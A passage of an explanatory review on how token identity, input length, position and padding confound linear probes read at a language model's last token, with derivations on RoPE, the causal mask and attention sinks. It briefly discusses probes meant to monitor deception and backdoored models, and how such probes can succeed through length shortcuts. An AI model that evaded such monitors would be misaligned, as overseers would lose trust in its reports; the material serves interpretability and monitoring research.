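# Token identity, input length and padding as confounds when probing a language model at one token

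## What a probe reads at one token, and how a confound enters

Researchers use probing to find out what information a neural network holds at a given point in its computation. They run a language model on inputs whose labels they know, such as true and false statements or harmful and harmless requests, and record numbers the model computes as it processes them. They then train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from those numbers, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to studies from 2015 of word embeddings, the fixed vectors that stood for words in older systems. Safety researchers have since adopted it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, cites probes for the truth of a statement, for deception in a response and for imminent misbehaviour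 in a model with a planted backdoor. Probes are appealing partly because training one takes a few hundred labelled examples and running it takes one matrix multiplication per input.

Texts vary in length and a simple classifier needs an input of fixed size, so researchers commonly give the probe the model's activations at one token, most often the last. Besides the concept of interest, these activations can reflect which token it is, how much text comes before it, and any mistakes in preparing the inputs. A confound is a property that correlates with the label in the data but isn't the concept the researcher means to detect. A probe can score well by detecting a confound, even if it doesn't detect the concept at all.

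### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, before a language model processes it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) puts the typical size of that vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A token may be a word, a fragment of one, a punctuation mark or some whitespace. The *Glossary* in Hugging Face's documentation gives the example of "VRAM", which one tokenizer splits into "V", "RA" and "M". Token identity means which vocabulary item is at a given position. The length of an input is its number of tokens, including the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that some tokenizers put before every text.

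The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each update every vector. The vector for one token at one layer is its hidden state, which many papers call the residual-stream activation. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, writes h_t^(ℓ) for the state at position t after layer ℓ. The state at layer 0 is the token's embedding plus a contribution from its position, before the model has used any of the surrounding text. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page lists 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers for the default configuration of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, so each token has 13 hidden states, counting layer 0. The newer models that Tsatsos probed use between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers per state.

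Information moves between tokens through attention, which mixes vectors from different positions in a weighted sum. Models that generate text from left to right, known as decoders, use a causal form of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k + M) V

Here Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are three linear transformations of the hidden states, and d_k is the size of a key vector. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, and the softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add to 1. The matrix M makes the operation causal. Its entry for row i and column j is minus infinity whenever j is greater than i, which sets the weight on every later token to zero. Token t can therefore use information only from tokens 1 to t.

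### Why researchers read the last token

In the false statement "The capital of France is Rome," the hidden state at "France" cannot reflect the error, because "Rome" comes later. A probe for truth needs a state that could in principle contain the answer, and only the final token's state can draw on the whole statement. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives this reason for probing the last token in all 113 of its classification datasets, whose prompts run from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and notes that most probing studies do the same.

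The final position is also useful because the model computes its next-token prediction from the state there. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, used this to compare a probe with the model's own answer at the same position. On questions where the evidence in the prompt contradicted common sense, the probe recovered the answer that the evidence supported about 97% of the time, while the model's Yes or No output matched that answer only about half the time.

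Probing the last token is not always best. EleutherAI, a research group, compared last-token probes with probes on activations averaged over all tokens. Averaging generally did better on one collection of datasets and worse on another.

Which token comes last also depends on formatting. Chat models wrap each prompt in a template, and the Qwen3 template ends every prompt with the same newline. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which studies the difference between short-term and long-term choices, reports probe accuracy of about 93% at that newline and 99.2% at the last token of the choice text. It attributes the difference to the newline being a generic position, while the token inside the choice encodes the choice's meaning directly. That is plausible, but the choice token, unlike the newline, varied between prompts, so reading there also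 gave the probe access to the token's identity, which may correlate with the label. The two accuracies are consistent with either explanation.

### The probe and its score

The token whose hidden state goes to the probe is the read token, and its index in the input is the read position. A linear probe, in its most common form, is a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

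The vector h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability that the input belongs to the positive class. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and Tsatsos points out that the probe's score depends only on the component of the state along that direction.

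This procedure does not ensure that w represents the intended concept. In Braun's words, a probe trained on two sets "will use anything that separates them". If deceptive examples are longer than honest ones, and length shifts the hidden state in a consistent direction, then that direction lowers the training error just as a direction for deception would.

Researchers often report the result as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (many papers write AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect. Computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Suppose three deceptive statements have 12, 15 and 18 tokens and three honest ones have 8, 10 and 13. The deceptive statement is longer in eight of the nine deceptive-honest pairs, so a detector that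 only counts tokens has an AUROC of 8/9, or about 0.89.

### Four routes to the wrong property

The most obvious confound is the identity of the token being read. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can reach high performance by memorising which words go with which label. At the end of a text, even punctuation can predict the label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing in which the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. The same problem can arise with images, which vision-language models cut into patches, holding a hidden state for each. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), the task was to name the colour of node A in a diagram. On patches that contained coloured nodes, the probe was right 100% of the time because it predicted the colour of whatever patch it was reading,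 without having to establish which node was A. The remedy was to add training diagrams without a node A, for which the correct output was "not applicable".

Absolute position can differ even when the token is the same, since a full stop can be at index 9 in one input and index 90 in another. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so the index is represented from layer 0. Many newer models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which instead introduces position through attention. If a researcher probes the last word of each statement, and the true statements follow a longer preamble than the false ones, that word's position predicts the label regardless of what the statements say.

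Length can correlate with the label even in careful designs. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares correct and corrupted versions of the same problem, which rules out differences between problems as a confound. The two versions still differ in the corrupted value, so according to a footnote, digits, units, magnitude and length can correlate with the label by construction. Braun lists token count and character count among the nuisance features that a probe must outperform before its score is meaningful.

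In the standard set-up, length and position are one confound with two names. Number the tokens of an unpadded input from 0, and let T be its length. A probe at the end then reads position

p_read = T − 1

for every input. (Braun counts from 1, so there the state at the end is simply h_T.) The two quantities differ by a constant, which means that the label correlates with both to exactly the same degree. A regression that includes both cannot divide the credit between them, and collecting more examples of the same kind does not help.

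Separating the effects of input length and token position requires a change of design, and the causal mask limits which changes are informative. Reading every input at index 20 holds the position constant while total length varies, but the state at index 20 is the same whether the text stops there or continues for another 500 tokens. In a decoder, length can affect a hidden state only through the number of tokens up to the read token. To vary that number separately from the position, a researcher has to change the position numbers themselves.

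The remaining route for a confound is padding. Computers process inputs in batches, and a batch is a rectangular array, so shorter inputs need filler tokens to match the longest. An attention mask marks real tokens with 1 and filler with 0 so that the model ignores the filler, and position ids give each token's position number. Below, a three-token input shares a batch with a five-token one, first with the filler on the right and then on the left.

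```
column                        0      1      2      3       4

long input                    The    old    dog    sleeps  .
  attention mask              1      1      1      1       1

short input, padded right     Dogs   bark   .      pad     pad
  attention mask              1      1      1      0       0

short input, padded left      pad    pad    Dogs   bark    .
  attention mask              0      0      1      1       1
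  position ids, correct       -      -      0      1       2
  position ids, by column     0      1      2      3       4
```

If the software numbers positions by column, left padding moves "Dogs" from position 0 to position 2. Hugging Face advises users to pad GPT-2 on the right because the model uses absolute positions. With right padding, however, the short row ends in padding, so code that always takes the last column gives the probe the hidden state of a padding token. The library's GPT-2 classifier uses the last real token if the user has defined a padding token, and the last column otherwise. Left padding can also lead code to the wrong token. SemanticDiff's *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* page records a recent correction to one classifier in the library, which had found its token by counting the real ones. Under left padding, it read a token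 that came too early in the row, without warning.

Such errors matter for probing because they depend on input length. Each input is padded to the length of the longest input in its batch, so short inputs get the most filler and a padding error acts as a signal of length. If someone runs the positive and negative examples in separate batches, the amount of filler can differ between the classes even when their lengths are similar. Correct extraction removes this confound, but token identity, position and length can still confound a probe when the code has no bugs.

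### What a shortcut does to a claim

Suppose a deception probe has an AUROC of 0.95, but the deceptive examples were longer and token count alone achieves the same AUROC. How serious this is depends on what the researcher claimed.

If a probe relies on a shortcut, its score is not evidence that the model represents deception, although the model may still do so. Ding and Zhang guard against this by defining "encode" unusually strictly. The probe must recover the right answer, it must give the opposite answer on a twin prompt that differs only in the words that determine the answer, and control directions must perform at chance. A probe that relied on length or on the final token would have trouble with the twin prompts, which are nearly identical in both.

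"This probe classifies inputs like these" is a claim about the probe and a population of inputs. For this claim, the shortcut is harmless as long as the correlation lasts. If deceptive texts are also longer wherever the probe is used, it will keep catching them, but it can fail when the data shift and the correlation breaks. Tsatsos describes work by Wang and colleagues (2026) on probes for malicious requests, which turned out to depend on trigger words and on phrasing typical of instructions. A classifier that only counted words did equally well, and neither performed well on data from new distributions. The natural check on this claim is therefore to test whether the probe works on data from another source, format or length, which researchers call transfer, though the test is only informative if the shift breaks the correlation.

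Some authors go further and say that the model uses the concept. Even a probe free of confounds cannot establish that, because later layers may never use the property it decodes (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). This may not matter for monitoring. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes an internal feature that tracks a name's grammatical role in a prompt. The feature detected that role with an AUROC of 1.00 even on new content and reworded prompts, although removing it changed the model's output less when the prompts were reworded.

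Token identity is sometimes part of the concept being probed rather than a confound. Whether a word is a noun or a verb depends largely on the word itself, so a part-of-speech probe should use it, whereas a final full stop is no part of what deception means. Part of speech also depends on context. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the example of "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" but can be a verb elsewhere. For concepts of this kind, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose measuring what the hidden state adds to the word's identity. After accounting for identity, they found part of speech and similar properties accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

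## Evidence from the architecture: how token, position and length reach the hidden state

A decoder's equations determine which properties of an input can affect the hidden state at the read token, so these properties can be identified without a probe or a dataset. The effect of token identity is direct and easy to trace, as is the effect of position in GPT-2. Position has a less direct effect in models that use RoPE, and several recent papers have tried to explain it. The equations alone do not show how much these properties affect a particular probe.

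### Token identity

A hidden state starts as the embedding of its token, which is a row in a learned table with one row per vocabulary item. Each layer then has two parts: attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, as the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of language models, explains. After L layers the state at position t is

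h_t^(L) = h_t^(0) + a_t^(1) + m_t^(1) + … + a_t^(L) + m_t^(L)

where a stands for the attention outputs and m for the MLP outputs. A linear probe computes w·h + b, so its score is a sum over the same terms. One of them is w·h_t^(0), the contribution of the read token's own embedding. If the positive examples end in a full stop and the negative ones in a question mark, this term can differ between the classes at any depth.

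Later layers may add vectors that cancel or dwarf the token embedding, which can make it hard to read from the hidden state. But the first MLP also takes the embedding as input, so its output varies with the token, and token identity can persist in a form that no longer resembles the original embedding. At layer 0 of a RoPE model, the hidden state depends only on the token, so a probe that reliably beats chance there must be using token identity.

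### Learned position vectors

GPT-2 adds position at the very start:

h_t^(0) = e(x_t) + p_t

Here e(x_t) is the embedding of the token at position t, and p_t comes from a second learned table, which has 1,024 rows in Hugging Face's default configuration. A probe at layer 0 therefore computes w·e(x_t) + w·p_t + b. If every input ends in a full stop but the deceptive ones are longer, the first term is constant while the second varies with t, and training can produce a w that uses this variation to separate the classes.

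The position vector p_t also affects the first layer's output. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) approximates its contribution there as p_t + MLP(p_t), where MLP is the first layer's MLP. Adding this sum to the first layer's output has roughly the same effect as adding p_t before the layer.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, measured how much models depend on position vectors. They gave 33 public models the same text twice, the second time with every position id raised by a constant. Twelve of the models, including GPT-2, use learned position vectors. Raising the ids by 256 cut these models' accuracy on simple tasks, such as copying words and adding small numbers, by 0.13 to 0.52, depending on the model. The other 21 models use RoPE or ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to distance.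 In 32-bit arithmetic, raising the ids changed only 40 of these models' 948,000 answers.

### Why rotary scores depend only on distance

RoPE acts inside each attention head, one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel. The head splits its query and key vectors into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in the plane, and rotates it about the origin by an angle mθ, where m is the token's position. Each pair has its own θ, from 1 radian per token down to roughly a ten-thousandth of that in a common configuration.

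Write R(φ) for a rotation by the angle φ. For a query q at position i and a key k at position j, one pair contributes

(R(iθ) q) · (R(jθ) k) = qᵀ R(iθ)ᵀ R(jθ) k = qᵀ R((j − i)θ) k

Transposing a rotation reverses it, so the two rotations combine into one rotation by the difference between their angles. The full score sums over all pairs, so it depends on i and j only through j − i. For example, let q and k both be the point (1, 0) and θ be 0.1. The product is cos(0.2), or about 0.98, at positions 50 and 48, and it is the same at positions 1,050 and 1,048.

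The derivation holds q and k fixed. In a real model, q is a linear transformation of the hidden state at position i. If an earlier layer has made that state depend on i, the query will usually depend on i too, and the rotation does not undo this. The derivation also covers only the scores, not their conversion into weights.

### How the causal mask brings position back

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace part of the return of absolute position to the softmax. With ℓ_ij for the score (or logit) that the query at position i gives to the key at position j, the weight is

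a_ij = exp(ℓ_ij) / Z_i, where Z_i = exp(ℓ_i0) + exp(ℓ_i1) + … + exp(ℓ_ii)

The causal mask limits the sum to token i and the i tokens before it, so the denominator Z_i has i + 1 terms. At the last token, i + 1 is the length of the input. Even if every score depends only on distance, Z_i depends on the query's position.

Suppose a head's scores are such that exp(ℓ_ij) is 1 for the token itself, 1/2 for the previous token, 1/4 for the one before that, and so on. At positions 1 and 3 the denominators are

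Z_1 = 1 + 1/2 = 1.5

Z_3 = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875

The previous token gets a weight of 0.5/1.5, or 0.333, at position 1 but only 0.5/1.875, or 0.267, at position 3. As i grows, the denominator approaches 2 and the weight approaches 0.25, so in this head the weight barely changes after position 10. In a head that scores all tokens equally, the denominator is i + 1 and the weight on each token is 1/(i + 1), so the denominator keeps growing and the weight keeps shrinking. If only the BOS token contributed to such a head's output, the position could be calculated directly from the size of that output.

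A change in the attention weights matters only if the tokens contribute different vectors. When an input repeats one token, with no BOS token and no position vectors, the head averages identical vectors, so the result is the same whatever the weights. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) studies sequences of this kind, 64 copies of a token with at most one different token among them. In ordinary text the tokens differ, so the softmax denominator affects what the head writes into the hidden state.

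### Models with no position encoding at all

If the mask supplies position, a decoder should be able to learn it without RoPE or position vectors. Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained such models with up to 1.3 billion parameters in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022). The largest had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for the same design with learned position vectors. They then trained a small two-layer network on each layer's hidden states to predict each token's position in texts of 1,024 tokens. Its predictions were no better than chance at the input, but by the middle layers they were about as close to the true position as those for the model with learned vectors.

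The model also used word order. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a given token, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. They conjectured that causal attention lets the model estimate how many tokens precede the current one. In support of this, they trained a masked language model, in which every token can attend to every other, also without position encodings. Its perplexity was 147, compared with about 4 for similar models with position encodings.

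Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, turned the conjecture into a proof for a simplified decoder, which has no trained weights and no MLP. In the simplest case, all token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A token then scores 1 with itself and 0 with every earlier token. At position t (counting from 0), the softmax gives the token itself a weight of e/(e + t) and each of the t earlier tokens 1/(e + t). Once the layer has added the weighted average to the original vector, the squared length of the result is

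((2e + t)² + t) / (e + t)²

This comes to 4 at position 0, 1.58 at position 9 and 1.06 at position 99. Before the next layer, the model rescales all vectors to the same length, but the proportions of the mixture still differ between positions. The second layer's attention scores therefore depend on absolute position. The differences shrink as t grows, which fits Haviv and colleagues' finding that their position probe became less precise later in the text. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) connects the same phenomenon to the similarity between the hidden states of nearby tokens.

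Kim and colleagues also looked for the effect in three models trained with RoPE: Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. They averaged attention scores over 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and subtracted the mean score at each distance, which should leave no pattern if only distance matters. The first layer showed no pattern, but one remained from the second layer on, with values between about −1 and 1, compared with a typical range of −10 to 10 for the scores themselves. This is expected if the causal mask is the source, because a softmax denominator can affect scores only in later layers.

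### Measuring the leakage in attention scores

Ruscio and colleagues put a number on the departure from pure distance. For each head they fit two regressions to a sample of 4,000 query-key pairs. The baseline predicts the logit ℓ_ij from distance alone, with a separate free parameter for every value of i − j. The full model adds i and j themselves as linear predictors. The leakage is the gain in explained variance:

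ΔR² = R²(distance and absolute position) − R²(distance alone)

Because the baseline can take any shape, the metric does not count a complicated effect of distance as an effect of position. However, it can detect only a roughly linear dependence on position.

To measure how much of the leakage comes from the mask, they removed the mask from the trained models, so that every token could attend to the whole text and every denominator had the same number of terms. They attributed the remaining leakage to position-dependent content in the hidden states, and the leakage that disappeared to the mask. The inputs were 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each.

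| Model | ΔR² at positions 0–4 | Same, without the mask | Share attributed to the mask | ΔR² at positions 25–49 | ΔR² at positions 200–255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.254 | 0.050 | 80% | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.296 | 0.114 | 62% | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.313 | 0.161 | 49% | 0.017 | 0.003 |

In all three models, the leakage is large in the first five positions and small after about 25 tokens. A denominator that changes quickly at first and then levels off would produce this decline. The text's content seems to matter little, since average leakage in a smaller Llama model was about the same on random tokens as on natural text.

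The first token may explain part of the decline more simply. It is the key in five of the 15 query-key pairs possible within the first five positions, but in only a small minority of pairs later in the text. In Llama and Mistral, it is always the BOS token. If heads give BOS unusual scores, the regression will show an effect of absolute position even where no hidden state contains information about that position.

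The division between the mask and the hidden states is also rough. The metric concerns logits, and a denominator affects the logits only by changing what earlier layers write into the hidden states, so the two sources are not really separate. Removing the mask also changes every state, not just the denominators, and Ruscio and colleagues say their assumption that the two parts add up is approximate. For Mistral, the leakage that remains over the whole text is 12% of the original, a smaller fraction than in any single range of positions.

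The main limitation of ΔR² for probing is that it describes attention logits, so it captures only the position information that a head's fixed query and key matrices extract. A probe is trained on the label and can use the entire hidden state. Even if leakage is close to zero at position 250, a probe might decode position easily at token 500 or not at all. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the hidden-state direction that best predicted position in a smaller Llama model, leakage fell by only 3%. The attention scores therefore barely depended on that direction, though it might still be useful to a probe. Measuring how readable position is requires training a probe to predict it.

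### What the first token passes on

Under the causal mask, position 0 has no predecessors. Its denominator has a single term, its weight on itself is exactly 1, and no other token ever contributes to its state. Ruscio and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as

x_0^(ℓ+1) = FFN_ℓ( x_0^(ℓ) + W_O W_V x_0^(ℓ) )

where FFN_ℓ is the MLP of layer ℓ, and W_V and W_O are the matrices that attention applies to a token's content. Only the state at position 0 appears on the right-hand side. By induction, the state there is a fixed function of the first token at every layer, whatever text follows. Across eight prompts that began with the same BOS token, the measured variation was exactly zero at every layer they checked in Llama and Mistral.

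In many heads, later tokens attend heavily to this fixed state. An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention from the whole text, and it is usually the first token. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), this is because every later token can attend to the first token's state but none can change it.

Whether sink-reading heads carry information about the input depends on the tokenizer. Llama and Mistral start every input with BOS, so the sink contributes nearly the same thing each time and its identity cannot distinguish two classes. Qwen-2.5 does not, so position 0 holds the first token of the text. Ruscio and colleagues ran Qwen on 300 prompts that differed only in their first token. They recorded what the sink-reading heads wrote at position 64 and reduced each head's output to its main direction of variation. In two heads of layer 5,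 the identity of the first token explained 91.4% and 86.0% of the variance along that direction, compared with about zero when the labels were shuffled.

Those figures need some care because the prompts differed only in their first token, so every difference at position 64 had to come from that token. For the head with 86%, the main direction also covered only about a third of the output's total variance. The attention weights are better evidence that the effect also occurs on ordinary text. On the Wikipedia passages, both heads placed more than 99% of their attention from position 64 on position 0, so their output at position 64 depends almost entirely on the first token.

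A probe at the last token of a model of this kind can therefore detect how a text begins. If most of the harmful requests in a dataset open with "How" and most of the harmless ones with "What", that difference can directly reach the last hidden state, as can differences in later words. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that under a causal mask the influence of earlier tokens grows from layer to layer, which works against RoPE's mild bias toward nearby ones.

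Researchers disagree about whether a sink belongs to a token or to a position. When Ruscio and colleagues moved BOS to position 8, a strong sink appeared there, although in Llama a weaker one remained at position 0. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) argues instead that sinks do not depend on meaning. It reports an experiment that inserted a fixed token at a chosen position during training. The inserted token became the sink when it was near the start of the text, but from about position 16 onward the first token was the sink again. The dispute makes little difference for a probe, because in either case a head that attends to position 0 reads a state that depends on the token there.

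The first token also accounts for some of the position leakage. With the mask removed from Llama-3.2-3B, Ruscio and colleagues replaced the BOS embedding with a random token's, which reduced leakage in the first five positions by 40%. Without the mask, position 0 can attend to later tokens, so this result is evidence about the BOS embedding, not about the closed sequence of states that the mask creates. They did not isolate the source of the remaining 60%.

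### Position ids, and what bfloat16 does to them

These findings are consistent with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose RoPE models hardly responded when every position id went up by 256. Such a shift changes neither the distances between tokens nor the number of tokens before each one, so the attention denominators keep the same number of terms and the first token still attends only to itself. A RoPE model takes in position as distance from the start of the text, not as the value of an id, and that distance differs between the last token of a short input and the last token of a long one.

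Shift invariance also assumes exact arithmetic. Most large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. Shifting both positions by the same amount changes the angles by which the query and key are rotated, so their entries round differently. The rounding errors do not cancel, so the score changes slightly.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, shifted all the position ids of 4,096-token texts in LLaMA-2-7B and compared the attention weights before and after. The weights changed in bfloat16, but the change disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. Most of the change came from attention to the first token, and the change in the logits for that token grew with the length of the text. Wang and colleagues also trained long-context models on several documents at a time, numbering positions either continuously or from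 the start of each document. The two schemes are equivalent in theory because tokens could attend only within their own document, but restarting the numbering gave better results.

Low precision can do more damage if the software also computes the rotation in bfloat16, because the format stores positions 256 and 257 as the same number. *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that kept dropping the last digit of numbers it had to recall from long texts, such as giving 741811 for 7418118. Its developers traced the fault to RoPE at large positions and fixed it by computing just RoPE in 32 bits.

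More recent measurements suggest that the effect on a model's answers is usually small. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test in bfloat16, and the accuracy of the RoPE models changed by at most 0.022, excluding one small model that could hardly do the tasks in this format. The changes were statistically significant for only two models, both from the Qwen2.5 family. None of these studies trained a probe, and a probe may respond to differences too small to change an answer. The effect matters when left padding gives the same text different position ids in different batches, but not for unpadded inputs, because their ids always start at 0.

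### In principle, the last state determines the whole prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for a decoder with randomly initialised weights, the map from prompts to final-layer states at the last token is injective with probability 1 over the initialisation. Injective means that no two prompts produce the same state, so the last state in principle identifies the entire prompt, including token identity, position and the opening words.

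The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their last states as a function of the model's weights θ:

D(θ) = ‖ r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ) ‖²

All the operations in a standard decoder are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has probability zero of hitting. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights for which D is not zero, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once. They also show that a finite number of gradient descent steps cannot move the weights into the set where two prompts produce the same hidden state.

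They also looked for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and code, which make about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same hidden state at the last token in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last layer.

The theorem has exceptions, one of which concerns length. The published proof sketch separates two prompts of different length by giving their last positions different position vectors, but RoPE models do not have such vectors. In a RoPE model without a BOS token, three copies of a token and four copies of the same token produce the same last hidden state in exact arithmetic, whatever the weights, because attention only averages identical vectors. Adding a BOS token removes this exception, which does not arise in ordinary text.

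Rounding creates another exception. GPT-2's state of 768 numbers can take at most 2^12,288 values at 16 bits per number, but there are about 2^15,992 possible prompts of 1,024 tokens, so some of them must share a state. Nearly all of the possible prompts would be gibberish. For the texts in a probing dataset, it is reasonable to assume that each text has a unique state at its last token.

If the last state determines the prompt, it also determines everything that the prompt determines, including whether the statement is true, which token comes last, how many tokens there are, and whether that number is odd. A classifier with unlimited complexity and training data could recover all of these perfectly. Merely showing that the last state encodes deception is therefore no more informative than showing that it encodes whether the number of tokens is odd. The theorem also implies that the confounds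 are present in the state, but not that a linear probe trained on a few hundred examples will find them, or find them before the intended concept.

Information that the hidden state determines can still be hard to read from it. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt one token at a time, trying candidates until one reproduces the observed hidden state. On GPT-2 it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average. But the algorithm needs the hidden states at every position, and they leave an efficient method that uses only the last state to future work. They also note that a probe's failure is not due to missing information. A linear probe at chance level shows only that its training found no direction that separates the classes.

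## Evidence from decoding studies: how well probes recover tokens and positions

Researchers test how easily a simple classifier can read a confound from a hidden state by training a probe to predict a token's identity, its position or the length of the text. If such a probe succeeds, a probe for truth or deception could rely on the same property. The results depend heavily on the layer and the kind of token.

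### Neighbouring words

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how much one word's hidden state reveals about the words around it. Their main model was BERT, an encoder in which every token can attend to every other, so a state can reflect later words as well as earlier ones. The probe was a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained on 43,124 examples. It used one word's state to predict which of 8,282 possible words appeared a fixed distance away.

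| Word to name | Best accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 84.8% | 0 |
| The next word | 62.3% | 3 |
| The previous word | 51.2% | 2 |
| Two words away | 24.2% | 6 |
| Three words away | 14.7% | 5 |

At layer 0, before any attention, the probes' accuracy on neighbouring words was only 6% to 12%. Even that was presumably possible only because some words are common and some, such as "of" and "the", tend to occur together. The rise to 62.3% for the next word reflects information that attention brought in.

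The figure for the word itself seems low, given that the layer-0 state contains the word's own embedding. ELMo, an older recurrent model, gave almost the same figure (85.0%), so the limit is probably the probe's training data, in which many words must have been rare or absent. Exploiting a confound is much easier than naming one word out of 8,282. For example, a probe can use final punctuation if it can tell a full stop from a question mark.

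Kunz and Kuhlmann proposed the context-only hypothesis, that probes for grammatical tasks use only the identities of the neighbouring words. Other researchers had taken high accuracy on these tasks as evidence that BERT represents grammar, because they assumed that a probe that sees one word's state cannot work out relations between words by itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann argued that a study claiming to find linguistic structure should be able to reject the context-only hypothesis, and that existing studies could not. Their results also offer another explanation for why part-of-speech probes do best in the lower layers and parsing probes in the middle layers. A word's immediate neighbours are easiest to recover in the lower layers, and more distant words are easiest to recover in the middle layers.

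The hypothesis is most plausible for grammar, which depends heavily on nearby words. For truth, its plausibility depends on the dataset. Suppose the statements pair countries with capitals, and each country and each city appears equally often in true and false statements. A linear probe that just adds up a separate score for each word then does no better than chance, because truth depends on which country is paired with which city. If "Rome" appears mostly in false statements, the same probe can do well without any representation of truth.

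In decoders, a last-token state can reveal much more than the adjacent words. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) reconstructed 16-token Wikipedia passages from that state alone. They trained a small network to convert the state into input for a second language model, which wrote out the passage. The reconstructions contained roughly half of the original tokens. On a word-overlap score from 0 to 1, the best layer reached 0.64 for Gemma-7B, 0.55 for Mistral-7B and 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap fell on longer passages, but the general meaning was preserved better than the wording.

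However, the training used 640,000 passages, and the second model can fill gaps with likely words. A linear probe trained on a few hundred examples has neither advantage.

### The last token of a name

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested linear probes on two decoders, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At every layer, they trained separate probes to identify the current token, each of the three before it, and the next one, using 428,000 tokens of mixed text. On unseen text of the same kind, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually from layer to layer.

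The decline was far steeper at the end of a name. Feucht and colleagues ran the probes on factual prompts about subjects such as "Mount Passel", using 5,063 prompts for Llama-2-7b. At the subject's last token, the probes' accuracy in recovering that token and the ones before it dropped sharply in the early layers. The subject's first and middle tokens showed at most a weaker drop, and other tokens in the same prompts showed no such drop. Accuracy also dropped at the end of ordinary words that span several tokens, such as "northeastern", which Llama-2's tokenizer splits into four.

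Their explanation is that the model combines the pieces into a representation of the whole name or word, and that this overwrites the pieces. Single-token subjects fit this explanation, since they have no pieces to combine and the probes identified the previous token almost perfectly at those tokens. The probes' training data contained about as many sequences from subjects as from other text, so an imbalance in the data is unlikely to have produced the pattern.

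Erasure is an unreliable marker of names, however. Feucht and colleagues used it to search Wikipedia text for multi-token units. Words or names made up 44.9% of the sequences they found in Llama-2-7b, but only about 5% in Llama-3-8b. The rest included fragments such as "are brownish".

These results matter for choosing which token a truth probe reads. In "The capital of Argentina is Buenos Aires", the last token ends a name, so its identity may be hard to recover with a linear probe after the early layers. If a full stop is added and the probe reads that instead, the token's identity probably stays readable into later layers. Losing the identity of the name's last token does not remove the confound, though. If a representation of the whole name replaces those of its individual tokens, a probe can still learn that the name usually goes with one label.

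### Word identity and word form across layers

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared a word's lemma and its inflection in 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The lemma is the dictionary form, which is "walk" for both "walk" and "walked", and the inflection is a grammatical feature such as past tense or plural. When a word had several tokens, they read the last one.

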